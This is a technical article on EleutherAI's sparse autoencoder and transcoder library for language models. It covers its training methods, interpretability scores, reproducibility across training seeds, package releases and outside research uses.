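The ReLU autoencoders reconstruct less accurately but are much easier to trace, because a ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero instead of jumping. This is another exception to the developers' claim that TopK is at least as good as L1 in every respect.

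The margin graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it was worse at predicting the model's output in a test of whether Pythia-70M prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject. Li put the predicted latents back into the model and compared the effect on its output with the effect of the real intervention. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

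The switching comes partly from the TopK cutoff. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction can change a lot even though the model's activation barely changes, with the reconstruction error making up the difference. A new latent switching on downstream therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed by a similar amount. Rerunning the model and measuring the effect on its output is safer. At the number of interventions Li timed on a GPU, recomputing the latents exactly was also about 3.5 times as fast as using the margin graph.

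### Automated explanations of the Llama latents

The 64x set has about a million latents, too many for people to label by hand, so EleutherAI built a pipeline to label them with language models. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation, and a language model then tests the explanation. In detection, the model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads passages with individual tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

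In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI applied an early version to Belrose's Llama 3 8B autoencoders and to GPT-2 autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. The explanations for Llama scored worse than those for GPT-2. The researchers suggested that the Llama autoencoders' expansion factor was too small or that their latents needed more complicated explanations, but they had not tested either idea.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) then tested larger autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. An appendix gives their size as 65,000 latents, but the results and the published explanations give 262,000, which matches the 64x set. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated each explanation from 40 passages of 32 tokens. The table gives the median scores.

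| What the pipeline explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B residual stream, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B MLP outputs, 262,000 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B residual stream, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Untrained TopK autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
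| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

EleutherAI's autoencoders scored highest, but the comparison with Gemma does not isolate the effect of the library, because the language model and number of latents also differ. Within Gemma, the larger autoencoder scored better than the smaller one. The gap between latents and neurons in Llama is much larger, and the neurons did no better than an untrained autoencoder.

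The test behind these scores is easier than it looks because the passages that do not activate the latent are chosen at random, and most have nothing to do with the explanation. In the July experiments, EleutherAI instead took the counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions, and accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. An explanation may therefore identify the right general topic without distinguishing a latent from similar ones. The researchers noted that similar latents often activate on the same passages and that they had not filtered these passages out, so some of the scorer's answers that were counted as wrong may have been correct.

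Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing explanations costs $200 per million latents, and that testing them by fuzzing, with 100 passages each, costs about $6,800 per million. EleutherAI published its explanations for the 64x set with Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, so users don't have to repeat this work. Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* has a page for each latent, but in 2025 users could not run their own text through these autoencoders on the site.

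### Whether another training run finds the same latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used EleutherAI's library to test whether autoencoders with different random seeds, and so different starting weights, find the same features. They would if a released checkpoint were a list of the features in the language model.

Paulo and Belrose first trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. Latents have no fixed order, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents one-to-one across the two autoencoders in the way that maximizes average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They matched encoder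 directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. If the same share applied to EleutherAI's 32x autoencoders for Llama 3.1, which also have 131,072 latents each, a second run would reproduce about 39,000 of the latents in each.

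Adding more training runs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents were hard to explain, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest available counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words.

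Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap fell with more latents or a larger *k* and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A model may therefore still represent a concept even if a user finds no latent for it in a checkpoint.

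Li notes that no public release includes a second training seed. To check which latents in EleutherAI's checkpoints are reproducible, users have to train another autoencoder themselves and compare the two.

Later work suggests that latents that fail to reappear matter less than their number implies. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The higher average probably reflects the smaller autoencoders and the different model, since both groups found that the matching method made little difference.

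Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The directions of the unstable latents fell within a similar region of activation space from run to run. Different seeds seem to divide this region differently, so an unstable latent can reflect something real in the model without being a natural unit of it.

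Li's experiments support this interpretation. A single latent from one autoencoder was enough to express only 20% of another's decoder directions. Combinations of several latents recovered 57% of the attribution graph between layers, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. A low count of shared latents therefore understates how much two autoencoders have in common.

Some methods also make the latents themselves more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new autoencoder from them, which reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one. On Gemma 2 2B, this made TopK autoencoders from different seeds more alike throughout training, without having to train many of them first.

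## The renaming to sparsify, transcoders and later versions

EleutherAI renamed the repository from `sae` to `sparsify` between late January and mid-April 2025, after the library had begun to train transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. The README of November 2024 mentions only autoencoders. Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software, still listed the repository as EleutherAI/sae on 27 January 2025, with the description "Sparse autoencoders". By 13 April, the example code in Lucia Quirke's *Sparsify Hooks* (2025) imported the library as `sparsify`. The developers give no reason for the change in the README, but the likely one is that the old name no longer covered everything the library did. The repository's new description is "Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders".

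### The package and its releases

Users could soon install the library from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, as `eai-sparsify`. The name `sparsify` was already taken by an unrelated Neural Magic tool for making models run faster (*sparsify 1.7.0*, 2025). Neural Magic stopped supporting that tool in June 2025, after Red Hat bought the company. Code still imports EleutherAI's package as `sparsify`, but `pip install sparsify` installs Neural Magic's tool. EleutherAI also uses the `eai-` prefix on PyPI for `eai-delphi`, its library for explaining latents.

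piwheels' *eai-sparsify* (2025) lists ten releases. Four of them, from 0.0.1 to 1.1.1, came out on 16 April 2025, and two more followed the next day. Versions 1.2.0, 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 appeared between 22 and 30 September, and 1.3.0 on 17 November. The developers number releases by labels in their commit messages, and GitHub built and published 1.3.0 automatically after a change to the main branch. Six versions in two days therefore need not mean that the library changed much.

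Version 1.3.0 was still the newest on PyPI in May 2026, although EleutherAI had updated the repository on 20 April. An installation from PyPI may therefore lack recent changes.

### How transcoders and skip transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder for an MLP reconstructs the MLP's output, while a transcoder predicts that output from the MLP's input. Each latent's encoder direction therefore responds to a pattern in the input, and its decoder direction is what the transcoder adds to the output in response. Users train transcoders by adding `--transcode` to the training command.

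Sparsity makes this prediction hard. While the same *k* latents stay active, a transcoder's output can respond to changes in its input along at most *k* independent directions. In Pythia-160M with *k* = 32, that is 32 out of 768, and a real MLP usually responds to many more. The skip transcoder, which Nora Belrose proposed, adds a linear path that bypasses the latents:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

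Suppose an MLP has one input and one output and computes 0.5*x* + ReLU(*x* − 1), a straight line with slope 0.5 that bends upwards at *x* = 1. A plain transcoder with *k* = 1 needs two latents to match it, one for inputs below 1 and one for inputs above 1. A skip transcoder can set *W*<sub>skip</sub> to 0.5 and use a single latent for the bend. That latent is active only for inputs above 1, where the MLP's output departs from the line 0.5*x*.

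The extra matrix is small. For Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, it adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

Training starts with *W*<sub>2</sub> and *W*<sub>skip</sub> at zero and *b*<sub>2</sub> at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially predicts the same vector for every token and explains none of the variance. An autoencoder can start by roughly copying its input if its decoder is initialized as the transpose of its encoder. This would not help a transcoder, because its target is the MLP output.

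### Whether transcoders are easier to interpret

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) made the first rigorous comparison of transcoder and autoencoder interpretability in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder for one MLP in Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder. Without knowing which one each latent came from, they judged whether it had an interpretable pattern. The two kinds were about equally interpretable.

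*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), a paper from EleutherAI, found a clear advantage for transcoders over sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained both on the MLPs of four language models, using 8 billion tokens for each and no AuxK loss. They scored about 500 latents per setting with EleutherAI's explanation pipeline, testing each explanation on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. The activating passages were drawn evenly from each tenth of the latent's activation range. The researchers also replaced the MLP's output with the sparse coder's and measured the increase in the language model's prediction loss.

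In the table, each pair of numbers gives the autoencoder's result first and the skip transcoder's second.

| Model | Latents | k | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Rise in model loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 74.6, 86.4 | 70.2, 80.9 | 1.10, 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 71.8, 86.9 | 67.2, 81.1 | 0.79, 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 78.4, 89.5 | 72.7, 83.8 | 0.49, 0.43 |
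| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 77.2, 85.7 | 71.7, 79.4 | 1.50, 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 80.5, 84.6 | 75.8, 79.6 | 1.60, 0.53 |

Skip transcoders won every comparison. Their explanations also held up better on passages where the latent was only weakly active.

The team trained plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M. With *k* = 32, a plain transcoder scored 85.4 on fuzzing, so nearly all the improvement in interpretability came from predicting the output from the input. But it raised the model's loss by 1.23%, more than the autoencoder did. Adding the skip connection reduced the increase to 0.73%.

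Some of the transcoder's accuracy comes from the skip path, a dense matrix that nobody has explained and that is no easier to interpret than the original model. The scores don't measure this drawback, and Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of the matrix to future work.

The choice of autoencoder may also explain part of the advantage. Dunefsky and his co-authors compared their transcoder with an autoencoder trained on the MLP's input, while Paulo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on its output. If inputs are easier to describe than outputs, an autoencoder trained on inputs would have some of the same advantage. The 2025 paper doesn't test such an autoencoder. Also, 50 latents of each kind judged by hand are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

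Another weakness is that the average score counts every latent equally, however often it is active. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced the latents of skip transcoders to be either 0 or 1. This raised the average interpretability score, but on a 135-million-parameter model the gain disappeared once they weighted latents by frequency. That was because the binary transcoders had developed uninterpretable latents that were active on a large share of tokens, in one case more than half. They advise against binary coders for most purposes, although in a single run on a larger model the binary version scored higher even after weighting. The problem is probably smaller in the comparison with autoencoders, since Paulo and colleagues found no large difference in how often the two kinds of latents were active.

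#### The advice to switch

Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers who train autoencoders on MLP outputs switch to transcoders, preferably with a skip connection. Their results support this for work that depends on interpretable latents. The two methods performed similarly on other measures. Skip transcoders did slightly better at sparse probing in later layers and about the same elsewhere. Absorption was about as common in both, though the results were noisy. They expected skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits but did not test this.

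The paper's second recommendation is for anyone training sparse coders on several layers, which is what the library was built for. It suggests training transcoders on the MLPs instead of autoencoders on the residual stream, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream yield very similar latents and training on all of them wastes computation. This goes further than the evidence, since the interpretability scores compare only sparse coders trained on MLPs. A transcoder also can't be trained on the residual stream directly, because it needs a component with an input and an output.

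The paper suggests working around this by adding the identity matrix to *W*<sub>skip</sub>, so that the transcoder adds its input to its prediction of the MLP's output. In Llama models, however, the MLP's input is a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the identity path would need the original vector instead.

#### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

By October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, had weakened the case for transcoders on different grounds. It examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents were near-copies of single MLP neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. These near-copies were a minority of the latents, but in late layers they typically accounted for about half of all activations or more.

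Many of the latents that recurred across training runs were neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. At about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. At about a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were copies. The instability that Paulo and Belrose found in autoencoders therefore affects transcoders too.

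This raises the question of whether the transcoder is needed. The researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained one linear map to correct the result. With these neurons in place of the MLP, the language model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction but has little effect on the model's behaviour.

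Transcoders still did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent was most active on the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. Neurons were also harder to interpret when the test included their weaker activations. A researcher studying late layers can reasonably try neurons first, since they take almost no compute to train, and use a transcoder for early layers or very specific concepts.

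### The released transcoders

EleutherAI released the skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B with the 2025 paper. Neither *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* nor the matching autoencoder set, *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*, has a model card, but the paper gives the training details: 131,072 latents, or 64 times the model's width, and 8 billion tokens of RedPajama v2. Researchers can use the two sets to compare the methods on the same model without training anything.

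EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* is better documented. Its transcoders cover the first 15 MLPs of a small reasoning model, with 65,536 latents each, and were trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The fraction of variance unexplained ranges from 0.01 to 0.37 across layers, so the figure for a given layer is worth checking before use. A later set, *skip-transcoder-SmolLM2-135M-128x*, was trained on only 1 billion tokens.

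Transcoders also need different handling from autoencoders when a researcher inserts them into a running model. Quirke's example code passes the module's input to a transcoder, or the module's output to an autoencoder, then replaces the module's output with the result.

### Replacing one large encoder with two small ones

With TopK, the decoder only processes the few active latents, but the encoder must compute a value for every latent to find the largest ones. The encoder therefore takes most of the computation. In a blog post, EleutherAI tested product key memory as a way to reduce the encoder's computation.

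Suppose a transcoder has 10,000 latents, arranged in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. One small encoder scores the rows and another scores the columns, and a latent's value is the sum of its row score and column score. The encoders compute 200 numbers per token instead of 10,000. To find the *k* largest latents, the code takes the *k* best rows and the *k* best columns, adds each of those row scores to each of those column scores, and keeps the *k* largest of the *k* × *k* sums.

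For example, let *k* = 2, and suppose the best rows are row 3 with a score of 5 and row 8 with a score of 4, while the best columns are column 1 with 3 and column 6 with 1:

| | Column 1 (3) | Column 6 (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3 (5) | 8 | 6 |
| Row 8 (4) | 7 | 5 |

The transcoder activates the two latents in column 1. Unlike an ordinary encoder, it can't activate the two latents on a diagonal together, except in a tie, because the values on both diagonals always have the same sum (8 + 5 = 6 + 7).

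The researchers compared product-key and ordinary skip transcoders on three layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model from Hugging Face. Each run used about 0.3 billion tokens. Expansion factors ranged from 32 to 512 for the product-key version and from 16 to 128 for the ordinary one.

The product-key transcoders could have up to four times as many latents as ordinary transcoders and still train faster. They needed more latents to reach the same accuracy, but at some sizes they reached it sooner. At an expansion factor of 512, they took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that were more accurate, partly because the largest ones fit in GPU memory only with a batch of 2 sequences instead of 32.

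Explanations of 200 latents from each transcoder scored slightly higher for the product-key version. Latents in the same group also had more similar decoder directions and explanations, which could help users browse them.

The researchers still doubted that the method was worth using, because it was not consistently faster across layers and the training curves suggested that longer runs would not close the gap in accuracy. They published the code on a separate branch of the repository, so it is not part of the standard library.

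### Fine-tuning and the experimental options

Fine-tuning was on an early to-do list and is now supported. Users pass the path of an existing autoencoder to the `--finetune` option, and training continues from its weights on text they choose. They can use this to adapt a released checkpoint to a new kind of text with little compute.

The README, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, labels three other options experimental:

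- **Gradual reduction of k** (`--k_decay_steps`). Training starts with many active latents and lowers the number in a straight line to the final *k*. More latents receive a gradient in the early steps, which may keep some from dying. The product-key experiment used such a schedule for the first four-fifths of training.
- **GroupMax** (`--activation groupmax`). The library divides the latents into *k* equal groups and keeps the largest in each.
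- **End-to-end training** (`--loss_fn ce` or `--loss_fn kl`). The sparse coder learns from its effect on the language model's predictions instead of from its reconstruction error.

GroupMax can keep different latents from TopK. If six latents have encoder outputs of 3, 2, 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and *k* = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2. GroupMax, with the first three latents in one group and the last three in the other, keeps 3 and 0.5. Quirke and colleagues introduced GroupMax because they wanted to train binary coders with Gumbel-Softmax, a method that replaces a hard choice among options with a random, smooth one so that gradients can pass through it. Training became unstable with TopK, but was reliable once they split the selection into *k* separate choices of one latent each. They did not show that GroupMax is better than TopK for ordinary coders.

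End-to-end training addresses the problem that an accurate reconstruction can still lose information that affects the model's predictions. The cross-entropy loss (`ce`) measures how well the model predicts the next token with the sparse coder in place. The KL loss measures how far its predictions move from those of the original model, so it better matches the aim of imitating that model. Both take more compute than the standard method, because gradients must pass back through the later layers of the language model.

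A compromise that takes less compute is to train on reconstruction first and use the KL loss only for a short final stage. Quirke and colleagues found that this can improve the model's predictions with a transcoder in place. But it had little effect on sparse probing, where the accuracy of ordinary skip transcoders changed by −0.3 to +1.7 percentage points across four layers of SmolLM2 135M.

Caching and evaluation by KL divergence are still on the to-do list. The KL evaluation is easier to do without, since Quirke's code already puts a sparse coder into the model and users only have to compare the outputs. EleutherAI keeps a separate repository for cross-layer transcoders.

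### Outside use in 2026

Researchers outside EleutherAI use both the released checkpoints and the training code. Li published tests of the Pythia autoencoders in November 2026, encoding and decoding activations the same way the library does.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* used the training code because no public autoencoders were available for the Qwen3 models. The team trained its own on the library's default dataset, a 10-billion-token sample of SmolLM2's training text, with *k* = 192, the value in the README's Llama commands. The paper gives a size of 26,624 latents for Qwen3-4B, but this must be a mistake, because it also lists latent number 66,391 for that model. An expansion factor of 32 would give 81,920 latents.

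The researchers looked for latents whose activity changed when they asked the model to reason step by step. They then told the model to answer without explanation, and raised five of these latents as it generated its first token. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, this increased Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 7.9% to 60.6%, about the same as asking it to reason. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 60.0%. Both models also wrote much longer answers, so the latents seem to have made them reason in text despite the instruction. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly for both models, but asking them to reason lowered it further.
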